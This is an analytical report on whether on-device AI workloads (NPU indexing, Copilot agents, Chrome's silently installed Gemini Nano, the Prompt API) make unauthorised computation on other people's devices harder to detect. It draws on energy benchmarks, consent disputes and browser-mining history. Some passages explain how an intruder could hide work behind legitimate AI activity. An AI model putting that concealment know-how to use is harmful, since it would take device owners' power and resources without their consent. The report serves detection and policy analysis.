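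The features that ordinary owners would notice had not yet been released. Microsoft said that Copilot, its AI assistant, would be able to use local files and models with the user's permission, and Millward reports that this was due "in the coming months". *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI* (Herrera, 2026) gives an example in which Copilot gathers the files for a tax return from different parts of a laptop without using the cloud. *Unmetered Intelligence* (2026), a report by the analyst firm Signal65, lists local AI that "runs continuously" on Windows as "Shipping / coming", which does not separate what people can use now from what Microsoft has promised.

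A task like gathering tax files would hardly change the baseline, because the user asks for it, it needs little computation and it is probably over in minutes. An agent that works for hours would change it more. If a programmer gives an agent a job at six in the evening and it finishes at two in the morning, a language model is running for most of that time on an unattended machine, opening files and perhaps using the network. An overnight agent resembles a program that secretly answers strangers' queries at night much more closely than indexing does, because the agent runs the same kind of model at the same time of day and for just as long.

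Running agents locally also removes a reason to limit their work. Cloud services usually charge by the token, so an agent left running produces a bill that somebody may question. Signal65 counts avoiding that charge as an advantage of local AI. The remaining cost is electricity, which an owner is much less likely to notice.

Most of the heavier work would probably run on GPUs rather than NPUs, though. Millward reports that Microsoft will offer a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model with more than 70 billion parameters. This version uses 2 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16, which shrinks it to just over 20 GB, still more than the 16 GB of memory that a Copilot+ PC must have. Microsoft is also preparing DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and would need about 71 GB even at 2 bits each. Both models would fit on the new laptop with 128 GB, where the GPU is likely to do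 most of the work. On cheaper machines, the NPU would run smaller models for shorter tasks. Overnight agents would therefore raise the baseline first on the GPUs of a few expensive PCs, which are also the machines an intruder would most like to use.

Users may not want AI agents in Windows. When Pavan Davuluri, Microsoft's head of Windows, announced the move towards agents in November 2025, customers quickly objected. He later told GeekWire that people would remain the users of Windows, but that it would "add these agentic workloads". Herrera notes that many users had also complained about Copilot's constant presence in Windows. Copilot needs permission to use local files and models, so the number of people who agree will matter as much as the number of PCs that can run the models.

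### Phones in 2026

Google is also adding features that act before the user asks. *Pixel 11 AI Features* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes "proactive" tools based on Google's Gemini models in the Pixel 11 phones, which were announced in August 2026. In November, Google brought what it calls Gemini Intelligence to some older Pixels (Hall, 2026, *Your Google Pixel just got a surprising amount of new features*). Some Gemini features run in the cloud, though, so they would not add to the phone's workload.

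Apple and Samsung had comparable features before 2026. iPhones can summarise notifications as they arrive, and Samsung's Now Brief puts together a short personal digest at certain times of day. Both need only brief bursts of computation.

A chip that runs more features is not necessarily busier. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google announces Tensor G6, bringing 4K Portrait Video and more*, reports that the Pixel 11's new chip runs local AI up to 3.5 times as fast as before. At that speed, a seven-second job would take two seconds, and Google would have to give the phone 3.5 times as much AI work to keep the duty cycle the same.

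## What can a neural processor do in the background, and what does it cost in power?

A neural processor (NPU) works best when running a trained model over existing material, such as a prompt, a photo or a folder of documents. It is worse at generating long texts, which a phone's CPU can usually do faster. It can do part of the work of training a model, but is poorly suited to cryptocurrency mining.

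Power is a serious limit on a phone. Continuous text generation uses 5% of the battery in less than 20 minutes, so an unplugged phone cannot do it all day without the owner noticing. On a plugged-in PC, background AI work could draw an extra watt constantly, which is enough for a lot of computation, and the owner would probably never know.

### Prefill and decode

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, the processor runs the prompt through the model, and it can process many tokens at once because the whole prompt is available from the start. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

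The two phases strain different parts of the hardware. Take a model with 1.5 billion weights of 4 bits each, which fill 0.75 GB. Each token needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 3 billion operations. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, measured the NPU of a 2024 phone, the Xiaomi 15, at just under 8 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It read the phone's main memory at 39.7 GB a second. At those speeds, the two phases would take:

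| | Prefill, 256-token prompt | Decode, one token |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the weights from memory | 19 ms | 19 ms |
| Arithmetic | 96 ms | 0.4 ms |

The weights are far too big for the NPU's 1 MB cache. During prefill, the NPU can fetch them once and use them on all 256 tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time and a fast matrix unit helps. During decode, it has to fetch them again for every output token. The useful arithmetic then takes about 2% as long as the fetching, so a chip with twice the TOPS would hardly decode any faster.

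Memory speed alone limits this NPU to about 53 output tokens a second. The same phone's CPU and GPU read main memory at 57–60 GB a second, which would allow nearly 80 tokens a second. The CPU can also keep more of the data it reuses in its 12 MB cache.

### What PowerBench measured

Cai and colleagues built a tool called PowerBench that reads the energy counters in Qualcomm's phone chips, for the whole chip and for each processor on it. They measured more than 400 configurations across four Android phones, five models and five frameworks (the software that runs a model on a device). The phones were cool and in airplane mode, with their screens off, so these are best-case results.

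The table gives some of the results for the OnePlus 15, a 2025 phone, running a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The energy figures cover the whole chip, and the watts are energy per token multiplied by tokens per second.

| Processor (framework) | Prefill, tokens/s | Prefill, J per 1,000 tokens | Prefill, watts | Decode, tokens/s | Decode, J per 1,000 tokens | Decode, watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
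| CPU (llama.cpp) | 300 | 15 | 4.5 | 56 | 97 | 5.4 |
| GPU (llama.cpp) | 755 | 11 | 8.3 | 50 | 140 | 7.0 |
| NPU (GENIE) | 1,464 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 23 | 320 | 7.4 |
| NPU (MLLM) | 967 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 34 | 87 | 3.0 |

With GENIE, Qualcomm's own framework, the NPU processed the prompt almost five times as fast as the CPU and used about a third of the energy. During decode, however, the NPU was less than half as fast as the CPU and used more than three times as much energy per output token.

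The second NPU framework, MLLM, also decoded more slowly than the CPU, but it used slightly less energy per token. It saves energy partly by storing the model's intermediate results as 16-bit integers, which made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Whether an NPU saves energy when generating text therefore depends on the software.

Prefill speed also depends on software. The open-source framework llama.cpp can also run on the NPU, but there it uses only the weaker general unit for matrix multiplication. On the OnePlus 15, it processed 115 prompt tokens a second on the NPU, well below its speed on the CPU. A similar software limitation may explain why one phone tested by Li and colleagues processed prompts faster on its CPU than on its NPU.

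Memory speed accounts for only part of the NPU's slow decode. On the Xiaomi 15, GENIE generated 21 tokens a second, when memory speed alone would have allowed 53. Communication between the CPU and the NPU is another cause. A round trip between them takes 20–30 microseconds, while many operations need only 1–3 microseconds of computation. Generating a token takes about 533 operations, so a round trip for each one would add 11–16 ms per token.

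NPU software also adds overhead because it usually has to set the maximum length of a conversation in advance. Each token then takes about as much processing as it would if the conversation had already reached that length. Raising the limit from 16 to 4,096 tokens slowed token generation by 20–24%.

The gap between processing a prompt and generating output was even wider in a more recent test. *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model on a phone's NPU processed 1,473 prompt tokens a second and generated 17.9 output tokens a second, so generating one token took as long as processing about 82 prompt tokens.

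They used this gap to design an agent that operates phone apps. An ordinary agent writes out its reasoning and then an action, such as tapping a button. Theirs lists the possible actions in the prompt, labelled A, B, C, and usually takes the model's preferred label as soon as prefill ends. This cut the time per step by up to 85%. If other developers copy the design, phone agents will give NPUs more of the work that suits them.

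### What 5% of a battery buys

*AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of an iPhone 14 Pro running Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Generating 100 tokens took about 3 mAh, or 0.1% of the battery. At that rate, background AI using 5% of the battery could generate about 5,000 tokens, or 3,000–4,000 English words.

*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy a newer phone, the Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, used to summarise a short text in up to 100 tokens on its CPU alone. Each run took about 50 J with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and over 300 J with a 9-billion-parameter one. The phone's 5,000 mAh battery holds roughly 70,000 J, so 5% of it is about 3,500 J.

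| Phone | Model and processor | Energy per 100 output tokens | Output tokens for 5% of the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 2 billion parameters | about 40 J | about 5,000 |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra | 0.5 billion, CPU | about 50 J | about 7,000 |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra | 9 billion, CPU | over 300 J | under 1,200 |
| OnePlus 15 | 1.5 billion, NPU | 9–32 J (chip only) | 11,000–40,000 |

The last row uses the PowerBench figures and assumes a battery the size of the Galaxy's. It looks much better than the others mainly because PowerBench counts only the energy the chip uses to generate tokens. Ehsani and colleagues counted all the energy the phone drew from its battery above its idle level, including the energy used to process the prompt. Their method is closer to what an owner would notice.

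Even on the PowerBench figures, the 5% (3,500 J) lasts only 8–19 minutes, because the OnePlus 15's chip drew 3.0–7.4 W when its NPU was generating text. Background text generation on an unplugged phone therefore has to be brief. An agent that wrote all afternoon would empty the battery. But a 50-token message suggestion uses about 0.05% of the iPhone's battery, so twenty of them a day would use 1%, which few owners would notice.

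These were all expensive phones. Ehsani and colleagues also tried mid-range and cheap ones, but the models did not run reliably on them, because of heat and a lack of memory.

Phones also use more energy than servers to generate the same text. Guégain and Coignion (2026), in *The Battery Price of edge AI*, compared an iPhone 14 and a Pixel 8 with a server that had one Nvidia A100 GPU. They concluded that the phones used on average three times as much energy per token as the server did when it handled 100 prompts at once. Their detailed results imply about three times as much for the Pixel but only about twice as much for the iPhone.

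The server is more efficient because it batches prompts. It fetches the weights once and uses them to generate the next token of many answers, so its decode looks more like prefill. When it handled one prompt at a time, it used 5.4 times as much energy per token as with batching, which made it less efficient than the phones. A phone with one user normally has only one answer to generate at a time.

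Moving AI work from servers to phones therefore tends to use more energy in total, but the phone's owner pays for it. Someone running unauthorised work on other people's phones has little reason to care that phones generate text inefficiently, because they don't pay for the electricity or the battery. This level of use adds little battery wear. Using an extra 5% of the battery a day adds up to 18 full charges a year, and Guégain and Coignion assume a battery lasts for 1,000.

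### Heat

A phone has no fan, so it must slow down when it gets too hot. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *EnerInfer* that with the NPU and memory at their highest frequencies, the outside of a phone could pass 42°C in 100 seconds and 45°C in 200. They treat 42°C as the limit for comfort. An owner holding the phone would probably notice the heat, but one who had left it charging in another room would not.

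The speeds in the PowerBench table are for cool phones. Long jobs run more slowly because the phone heats up. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), an iPhone 16 Pro started at 40.5 tokens a second and settled at 23.7 once hot, a loss of 41.5%. A Galaxy S24 Ultra lost 15% under gentler settings. The paper treats the lower, settled speed as the real limit for work that goes on for hours.

Software can avoid much of the heat when nobody is waiting for the answer. People read about five tokens a second, far slower than these chips can generate them, and background work may have no reader. Zou and colleagues ran another 1.5-billion-parameter model on a phone and found that running it 20% slower produced 40% more tokens per joule. By default, however, the phone ran its NPU and memory at full frequency throughout.

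Other default settings also waste energy. Cai and colleagues changed how often the CPU checks whether the NPU has finished and how soon the NPU goes to sleep, and they held the CPU at its lowest frequency. They estimate that these changes together cut decode energy by 53%, with a 14% loss of speed. A software update could therefore halve the energy a background feature uses for the same work. Anyone estimating computation from battery drain would then have to recalibrate.

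### One extra watt on a PC

Background AI doesn't drain a battery when a PC is plugged in. If it adds one watt continuously for a year, the PC uses an extra 8.8 kWh (1 W × 8,760 hours), which costs $1.75 at 20 cents per kWh.

Most NPUs probably add less than one constant watt at present. Zou and colleagues ran 300 models on a laptop's NPU, and at one frequency setting the NPU and memory together drew 2.6–3.8 W, depending on the model. At 3 W, the NPU would have to work eight hours a day to average one watt. With Recall on, the laptop in the earlier estimate used its NPU for about an hour a day, which at 3 W comes to about 1.1 kWh a year. An idle NPU can draw no power. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports 0 W for the idle NPU in Apple's M1 chip, because the chip cuts the NPU's power completely between jobs.

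Ordinary use changes a PC's power draw by far more than a watt. Bryngelson (2026), in *A predictive, per-engine energy roofline of the Apple Neural Engine*, measured a MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro chip. The chip drew 1.2 W at idle, and multiplying large matrices on the GPU added 53.3 W. Twenty-seven minutes of this work uses as much energy as a constant extra watt does in a day. Pham and colleagues ran a coding agent on an older MacBook Pro for about ten minutes, and the GPU repeatedly passed 40 W and reached nearly 95°C.

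An owner would therefore be unlikely to notice one extra watt on an electricity bill. It would be easier to detect at night, when it would raise the M5 Pro's power draw from 1.2 W to 2.2 W, but the owner would have to measure the idle machine and know its previous idle draw.

One laptop described earlier, whose battery life fell from 10–12 hours to about three, does not fit these figures. If its battery held 70 Wh, its average draw rose from 6–7 W to 23 W, several times what Zou and colleagues measured for an NPU and memory. Either the laptop's NPU used far more power than the one they measured, or the activity also kept the CPU and other parts busy. The second explanation is plausible, since Cai and colleagues found that the CPU can use up to 30% of the energy when a phone's NPU runs a model.

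### Do operations rise faster than watts?

Because NPUs use little power, constant background AI might add a huge number of operations to a device's baseline but hardly any watts. The PowerBench results for the same model on the OnePlus 15's CPU and NPU allow a rough test of this.

| Change from CPU to NPU | Tokens per second | Watts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill (GENIE) | × 4.9 | × 1.8 |
| Decode (GENIE) | × 0.4 | × 1.4 |
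| Decode (MLLM) | × 0.6 | × 0.6 |

The idea holds for prefill, where the work rises much more than the power, but not for decode. In decode, work and power fall together with MLLM, while with GENIE the chip does less work and uses more power.

Much background work resembles prefill. To index a document or analyse a screen snapshot, a model takes in a lot of data and produces a short result. An agent that writes code or long answers overnight spends far more time on decode, and its power use rises roughly in step with its output.

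The NPU's efficiency advantage over a GPU is also smaller than you would expect from the wattage, because the NPU draws fewer watts mostly by doing less work each second. On the M5 Pro, large matrix multiplications added 9.5 W on Apple's NPU and 53.3 W on the GPU, but the NPU was 3.6 times slower, so it did only 1.55 times as much arithmetic per joule. The GPU was about 5% more efficient for convolutions, the main operation in many image models, and moved over 13 times as much data per joule for simple operations on long lists of numbers. Bryngelson's figures come from Apple's power estimates, which leave out memory, but including memory would change the comparison only slightly.

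Even so, one watt supplies 86,400 J a day. If a PC matched the efficiency of the OnePlus 15's NPU, that would be enough to process about 15 million tokens of prompt (about 11 million English words), or to generate between 270,000 and 1 million tokens. An owner who judged a PC's activity by its power use would underestimate how much text it could process in the background, particularly if the work was mostly prefill.

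### Inference, training and mining

Manufacturers designed NPUs for inference. During inference, the weights do not change, so software can convert them to a low-precision format and arrange them for the hardware just once. Most matrix sizes are known in advance. Small rounding errors usually do not change the model's answer much.

Even then, a developer cannot always choose which chip runs a model. Each manufacturer has its own software for using the NPU, and this software supports only certain operations. On Apple's devices, the only official way to use the NPU is through Core ML, which automatically assigns each part of a model to the NPU, the GPU or the CPU. Bryngelson had to use a different method to be sure that the measurements were of the NPU.

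Training is harder. A training program runs the model, compares the output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to find how much to adjust each weight. These adjustments, called gradients, are often tiny, and a low-precision format can round them to zero. Training the whole model also requires memory to store a gradient and other records for every weight.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, ran part of this work on a phone's NPU. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Each training step still multiplies by the original weights three times: once forwards, once to recompute results that the phone had no room to keep, and once backwards. The existing NPU software supported only forward multiplication, so they wrote new routines for the backward step.

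They used 8-bit weights for most layers and 16-bit weights for the most sensitive ones, because the 4-bit weights common for inference on phones made one model's gradients useless. They also scaled each row of numbers up or down to fit the NPU's 16-bit format.

The system was faster and used less energy than training on the CPU alone, and the trained models came close to ones trained on large GPUs. But the CPU still ran the training program, handled the extra weights and made every adjustment. It is designed for personalising a model overnight, in jobs that last for hours and pause when the phone gets hot or its owner needs it.

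Heat slows such jobs. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), every training run on an iPhone spent most of its time slowed by heat. In one test, after an hour of training, each step took more than twice as long as when the phone was cool. After training stopped, the phone regained nearly all its speed within six minutes, but the heat indicator iOS gives apps took 26 minutes to return to normal. A long training job can therefore leave a sign in that indicator for a while after it ends.

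Neural processors are poorly suited to mining most cryptocurrencies, judging by the chip's design rather than any measured mining speed. A miner tries many inputs to a hash function, which scrambles data into a number that can't be predicted without doing the calculation. Bitcoin's hash function shifts and combines 32-bit whole numbers in a long series of steps. Each step needs the exact result of the one before, so a single wrong bit ruins the attempt, and none of the steps involves multiplying a large matrix.

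The NPU's more general unit could carry out such steps, but the matrix unit, the reason to use the chip, would sit idle. Hao and colleagues describe NPUs as having few hardware threads, each of which works on a large block of data. A GPU's threads can branch and read memory independently. Cai and colleagues found that one phone's GPU was about twice as fast as the NPU's general unit, even in 8-bit arithmetic.

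Some currencies, such as Monero, use a mining method that suits CPUs and depends on reading memory in an unpredictable order. That method would suit an NPU even less. In tests by Cai and colleagues, when each read depended on the one before and the data filled 2 MB, the NPU took 72 nanoseconds per read and the CPU less than 15. A currency based on multiplying matrices would suit an NPU better, but it would not be hash-based mining in the usual sense.

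A busy NPU can therefore help hide only work that runs on the NPU, which is mostly inference. An unauthorised miner would still have to use the CPU or GPU, where a high load with no obvious cause is as suspicious as it was in 2015. A training job like the one Zheng and colleagues built would keep both the NPU and the CPU busy for hours.

On the phones in the PowerBench tests, the program that secretly answers strangers' queries at night would run fastest if it processed the prompts on the NPU and generated the answers on the CPU. Indexing on the NPU might then hide the work on the prompts, but it would not hide the work on the answers. To hide that, the intruder would need legitimate software that also kept the CPU busy at night, such as the owner's own agent.

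The processors also share the phone's main memory, so heavy work on one can affect the others. Cai and colleagues cite a study in which a language model running on the NPU made the app on the screen less responsive by competing with it for memory, while the model's own speed hardly changed. An owner might notice the slowdown and look for its cause in the list of running apps, although the NPU was doing the work.

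## When is computation on someone else's device unauthorised?

Malware is clearly unauthorised, and a feature the owner switched on is clearly authorised. People disagree about cases in between, such as a browser that installs an AI model without asking, or a website that uses its visitors' machines for its own work. A detector needs a rule for what to flag, and that rule can't come from processor readings, because a wanted job and an unwanted one can run the same model on the same chip for the same length of time.

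The person entitled to give permission is not always the user. If an employee leaves a company laptop running an AI agent overnight for a second job, the employee has agreed to the work but the employer, who owns the laptop, has not. Permission can also be specific or very general.

### Degrees of consent

| Degree of consent | Example | What the owner agreed to | How the owner can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
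| Switched on by the user | Recall's screen snapshots | That feature | Switch it off |
| On by default | Semantic indexing on a Copilot+ PC | Using Windows | Pause indexing |
| Installed silently | Chrome's language model | Using Chrome | Find the right setting |
| Started by a website | A mining script in a page | Visiting the page | Close the page |
| Malware | A hidden miner | Nothing | Find it and remove it |

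Software can move down this table after the owner installs it. In 2013, somebody at ESEA, a video-game league, added a Bitcoin miner to the anti-cheating program that players had willingly installed. The miner ran on about 14,000 computers. Some players noticed that their graphics cards were busy while their computers were idle, and ESEA later agreed to a $1 million settlement with the state of New Jersey. A detector that exempted every program the owner chose to install would have missed the miner.

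### Chrome's 4 GB download

The best-documented dispute about silent installation began on May 4, 2026, when the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on his blog, That Privacy Guy. On April 23 he had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated survey of 100 websites. A program opened each page, waited five minutes without typing or clicking, and closed Chrome before the next site. Nobody used the browser's AI features, but by April 29 the profile contained a 4 GB file called weights.bin, which holds the weights of Gemini Nano, Google's small on-device language model.

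macOS keeps its own log of changes to files, which Chrome cannot edit. According to this log, Chrome created a folder for the model at 4:38 p.m. on April 24 and moved the finished file into it 14 minutes and 28 seconds later, while the survey program was waiting on a page or moving between sites.

Hanff also cited reports from Windows users that Chrome downloaded the file again after they deleted it. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed this on a Mac, where the file came back several minutes after the reporter deleted its folder. The file was missing from a second Mac and from a colleague's laptop, and appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after a Chrome update. Google does not publish how many devices have the file. Hanff's middle estimate of 500 million assumes that about 15% of Chrome's users have it.

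Google told Engadget that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, and that the model supports scam detection and functions for web developers without sending data to the cloud. Chrome removes the model if the device runs low on resources. In February 2026 Google began rolling out a switch in Chrome's settings that removes the model and stops further downloads. Engadget thought Hanff had missed this switch, though Android Authority found that not every user had it yet. Google did not dispute in its statement that Chrome downloads the model without asking the user.

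The trigger for the download is less clear. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), last updated in November 2026, says that Chrome normally downloads the model when a web page first tries to start one of the browser's AI functions. In a new profile with scam detection active, however, a page can trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available. That would fit Hanff's survey, which involved visiting many pages without clicking on any. Hanff instead blames an internal Chrome setting, OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload, which was active in his profile. Under either explanation, the owner did nothing to request the model.

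Google's page also says Chrome does not automatically download the model again after removing it. This is hard to reconcile with Engadget's test, unless a web page or a Chrome feature requested the model in those few minutes.

Hanff argues that the download breaks European privacy law. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. Chrome works without the model, so in his view the exception does not apply. This is his professional opinion, not a court ruling. The argument is strongest for people who never use a feature that needs the model, and weaker for those who have chosen to use Chrome's on-device scam checks.

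### Downloading a model and running it

Most of Hanff's evidence concerns the download. Downloading a model uses disk space and data, while running it uses energy and processor time, and an owner might accept one but not the other. The rule Hanff cites covers storing and reading information on a device, so it does not directly limit how long a processor may run afterwards.

Hanff's test found very little unrequested computation. Chrome had recorded one attempt to validate the model, and Hanff concluded from this that Chrome had run the model. Google also says that Chrome runs a short graphics test to decide which version of the model suits the device. Both should finish quickly. A detector that monitored only the processors would have found almost nothing to flag, but one that monitored the disk could have flagged a new 4 GB file.

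Once the browser has a model on disk, a website only has to send it a prompt. Websites could already run language models on visitors' machines, but they first had to send the weights, which can take minutes and use gigabytes of data. *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, a developer's blog post from May 2026, points out that each site that supplies its own model this way has to make the visitor download it separately.

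### How a web page uses the browser's model

An API is a set of functions that one program offers to others. The Prompt API lets a web page send text, images or sound to the browser's own language model and receive the answer. For example, a shop's page could sort customer reviews into complaints and praise without sending them to a server.

According to MDN's *Prompt API*, a web page can start a session with the browser's AI model only if it uses an encrypted connection and the user has recently interacted with it. An ordinary click is enough, and the user need not know that it has this effect. *You can finally use the new Prompt API* reports that Chrome's open-source code doesn't limit how many prompts the page can then send or how often, although a closed component that runs the model might. Chrome gives visible tabs priority over hidden ones, and temporarily disables the API if the model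 crashes three times. An advertisement embedded from another site can use the model only if the page allows it.

These safeguards mostly stop one page from interfering with another. The draft specification for the Prompt API refers readers to the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft *Writing Assistance APIs* for its security rules. *Writing Assistance APIs* says a background tab should not be able to block the tab in front by sending prompts in a tight loop. It suggests queues, rate limits and abuse detection, but requires none of them. A page that used an otherwise idle graphics chip for an hour would not interfere with any other page.

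On May 5, 2026, Google released Chrome 148, which switched the API on by default on desktops but not on phones. Microsoft had planned to include the API in Edge with a different model, but the day before Chrome's release, an Edge developer wrote in the discussion under Bogadi (2026), *Intent to Ship*, that Edge would switch it off for now. His main concern was that websites built around one company's model might not work with another's. MDN still labels the API experimental and lists two browser vendors as opposed.

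Those two are Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Apple's WebKit team, which makes the engine Safari runs on. Both worry that websites will come to depend on the quirks of Google's model, CyberInsider reports. The WebKit team also objects that a page can run the model without the user's consent, silently draining the battery and using the processor. On May 22, the group that approves these features for Chrome's underlying software asked the API's developers for four improvements, including a shared set of tests. All four concerned compatibility between browsers, and none would limit how much computation a page can use.

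### Who should pay for the computation?

The Technical Architecture Group (TAG) of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) reviews proposed web standards such as this one. The group had trouble with the question of who should supply the computing power. In August 2025 one member asked, "Why are users expected to provide the compute?", according to the minutes in W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025).

Later that month, Cáceres (2025) posted the group's first review, warning that websites could exploit visitors' machines at scale by "answering other people's prompts on a user's device without the user knowing". This is very close to the laptop that secretly answers strangers' queries at night, except that the queries run through a web page instead of an installed program.

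The group withdrew that review within two days. Domenic Denicola, who was then editing the API's specification, had replied that the review contained several errors and quoted passages that did not exist, and he suspected that an AI had helped write it. The group apologised for the whole review. On computation, Denicola argued that the security rules already dealt with abuse.

In the second review, posted by Cáceres (2025) on November 10, the group replied that those rules deal with pages interfering with each other and do not stop a site from taking value from users by running work on their devices. The group could not reach a consensus on the API, partly because of concerns about privacy and compatibility. It also worried that sites would "offload" their computing to users. It considered this inappropriate for a wealthy site that already earns money from its visitors, perhaps through advertisements,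 but appropriate for a hobby site with no income.

A detector cannot apply that distinction, because the two sites could send identical prompts to the same model. Telling them apart would require information about each site's finances.

The group also conceded that the problem is not new. Pages can already run heavy work on a visitor's processor with JavaScript, the web's ordinary programming language, or on the graphics chip with WebGPU. The group compared abuse of the user's own device to cryptomining, and was content for the specification to refer to whatever protections those tools already have. It was more concerned about browsers that might run prompts in the cloud, where a page could spend the user's paid AI allowance. Chrome and Edge used only on-device models in October 2025, according to Grant (2025).

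Suppose a web page runs a language model on a visitor's graphics chip for ten minutes, drawing 40 watts and generating 30 tokens a second. That produces 18,000 tokens and uses 6.7 watt-hours, which costs the visitor about 0.13 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the site would otherwise have paid a cloud service 40 cents per million tokens, it saves about 0.7 cents. Over a million such visits, the site saves $7,200 and its visitors pay about $1,300 for electricity. Each visitor has little reason to investigate a loss of 0.13 cents, though some would notice the fan running.

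A site is more likely to use visitors' computing capacity for its own work, such as rewriting advertisements to match the page, than to sell it to strangers. Selling it would be harder because a visitor might close the page halfway through an answer, a small model's answers are not worth much, and the site could not easily check that an unknown computer had returned a genuine result. Visitors would disagree about whether using their machines for the site's own work is a feature or an abuse.

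### What happened to browser mining

Websites have used visitors' machines in this way before. Coinhive, launched in September 2017, offered a short JavaScript program that made a visitor's CPU mine the cryptocurrency Monero while the page was open. The site's owner received 70% of the proceeds and Coinhive kept the rest. Coinhive presented the mining as a way to pay for websites without advertisements. The W3C group later made a similar defence of hobby sites that borrow computing power.

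The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, tried Coinhive's mining script within days of its launch. Users quickly saw their CPU use jump, in some cases to nearly 100%, and found the miner in the page's code. The site's operators said they had meant to limit CPU use to 20–30%. Imitators of Coinhive soon appeared, and some sites made the mining harder to notice. Some opened a small window behind the Windows clock, and this hidden window kept mining at reduced speed after the user closed the main browser window.

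Criminals also inserted the script into other people's websites. In February 2018, attackers altered Browsealoud, a tool that reads web pages aloud. For several hours, more than 4,000 websites that used it made visitors' machines mine Monero for the attackers. One of the sites belonged to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. Neither the visitors nor the sites' owners had agreed to the mining, but on a visitor's machine it looked the same as mining that a site's owner had chosen.

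Coinhive had by then introduced a version of its mining script that asked visitors for permission, but few sites wanted it. In early 2018 the security company Malwarebytes, which blocked both versions, counted about 40,000 uses of it a day, against 3 million for the version that didn't ask. Asking was technically easy, but a site that asked could expect many visitors to refuse.

Ad blockers added Coinhive to their lists within weeks. The Opera browser included a mining blocker from January 2018, and Firefox blocked known miners by default from September 2019. Google had allowed Chrome extensions (small programs that add features to the browser) to mine if that was their only purpose and they told users. It banned mining extensions in April 2018, after finding that about 90% of those submitted to its store broke these rules.

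Coinhive closed in March 2019, mainly because mining no longer paid. It said its mining speed had fallen by over half after a change to Monero's software, and Monero had lost over 85% of its value in a year. If Coinhive's share of all Monero mining also halved, its dollar income would have fallen to about 7.5% of the earlier level. Blocking probably contributed, but the timing makes its effect hard to separate from that of the fall in price. Browser mining declined with Coinhive, while criminals went on installing miners on hacked computers and servers.

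Japanese courts disagreed about whether silent browser mining was a crime. A web designer had put the Coinhive miner on his music website in 2017 without telling visitors. One court acquitted him, a higher court convicted him, and the Supreme Court acquitted him in January 2022. The Supreme Court accepted that visitors had not meant to run the miner, but did not consider the program improper, partly because its effect on their computers was slight and similar to that of online advertising.

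Unwanted AI work would be harder to block than mining was. A blocker could recognise Coinhive by its code and the servers it contacted, and blocking every miner did little harm because hardly anyone wanted one in a web page. Wanted and unwanted prompts, however, reach the browser's own model by the same route. The browser could switch off the Prompt API, as companies can already do on Chrome browsers they manage, but owners would also lose the features they want.

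### Which rule could a detector use?

The disputes suggest three possible rules, and each gives a different answer.

| Rule: flag work if... | Chrome tests its model unasked | A site mines at low speed without asking | The owner's agent works all night |
|---|---|---|---|
| the owner did not ask for it | Flag | Flag | Ignore |
| it mainly benefits somebody else | Disputed | Flag | Ignore |
| it uses a lot of power | Ignore | Ignore | Flag |

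The first rule is closest to the ordinary meaning of "unauthorised", but it would also flag indexing, and an owner who got those alerts every day would probably switch the detector off. The second requires information about motives and contracts that the device does not have. The third requires only a measurement of power use, but it flags the agent that the owner wanted and misses the miner.

A detector could allow a list of known programs and ask the owner about the rest. That would catch much malware but not prompts from a web page, because those run inside Chrome, which would be on the list. The detector would need to identify both the program running the model and the site that sent the prompt.

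### Learning to ignore a busy machine

Lawful computation that starts silently could also teach owners to stop treating unexplained activity as suspicious, which is the third step in the argument. Each time an owner investigates a hot laptop or an unfamiliar process and finds only indexing or a browser feature, the next investigation seems less worthwhile. This reaction is reasonable, since most alarms of this kind are false.

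The Chrome dispute suggests that in 2026 people had not yet stopped caring about what was on their devices. They noticed an unexplained 4 GB file, weights.bin, and objected to it. Rumours spread online that it was a virus or spyware, and Android Authority reassured its readers that the file was "still annoying, maybe, but not nefarious". But unexplained computation may be harder to notice, because a file stays on the disk until somebody looks, while a burst of computation may leave nothing to find.

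The reassurance was correct, but it could also help an intruder. Someone who finds a strange folder called OptGuideOnDeviceModel can now search for the name, read that it belongs to Chrome and stop worrying, even if a criminal has given that name to a malicious folder.

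## When does a higher baseline make extra work harder to detect?

A higher baseline makes extra work harder to detect if the baseline is also harder to predict, either because it varies erratically or because nobody knows its normal level precisely. If a neural processor is steadily 30% busy, a rise to 35% is as easy to notice as a rise from a steady 2% to 7%. If its load often swings between 10% and 50% for no apparent reason, a reading of 35% is only weak evidence of extra work. The calculations below use invented loads because nobody has published the measurements needed for real ones.

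### Extra load compared with ordinary variation

Suppose a detector records every five minutes how busy a processor has been. Each reading is the sum of two things:

reading = baseline + extra load

The baseline varies around an average, and its standard deviation, σ, measures the typical size of that variation. A detector that knows the average can subtract it from every reading. That leaves the ordinary variation plus any extra load, s, so what matters is how large one is compared with the other:

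d = s / σ

Here d is the separation between readings with and without the extra load. The average does not appear in the formula. The table compares three processors, each with an extra load of 5 percentage points.

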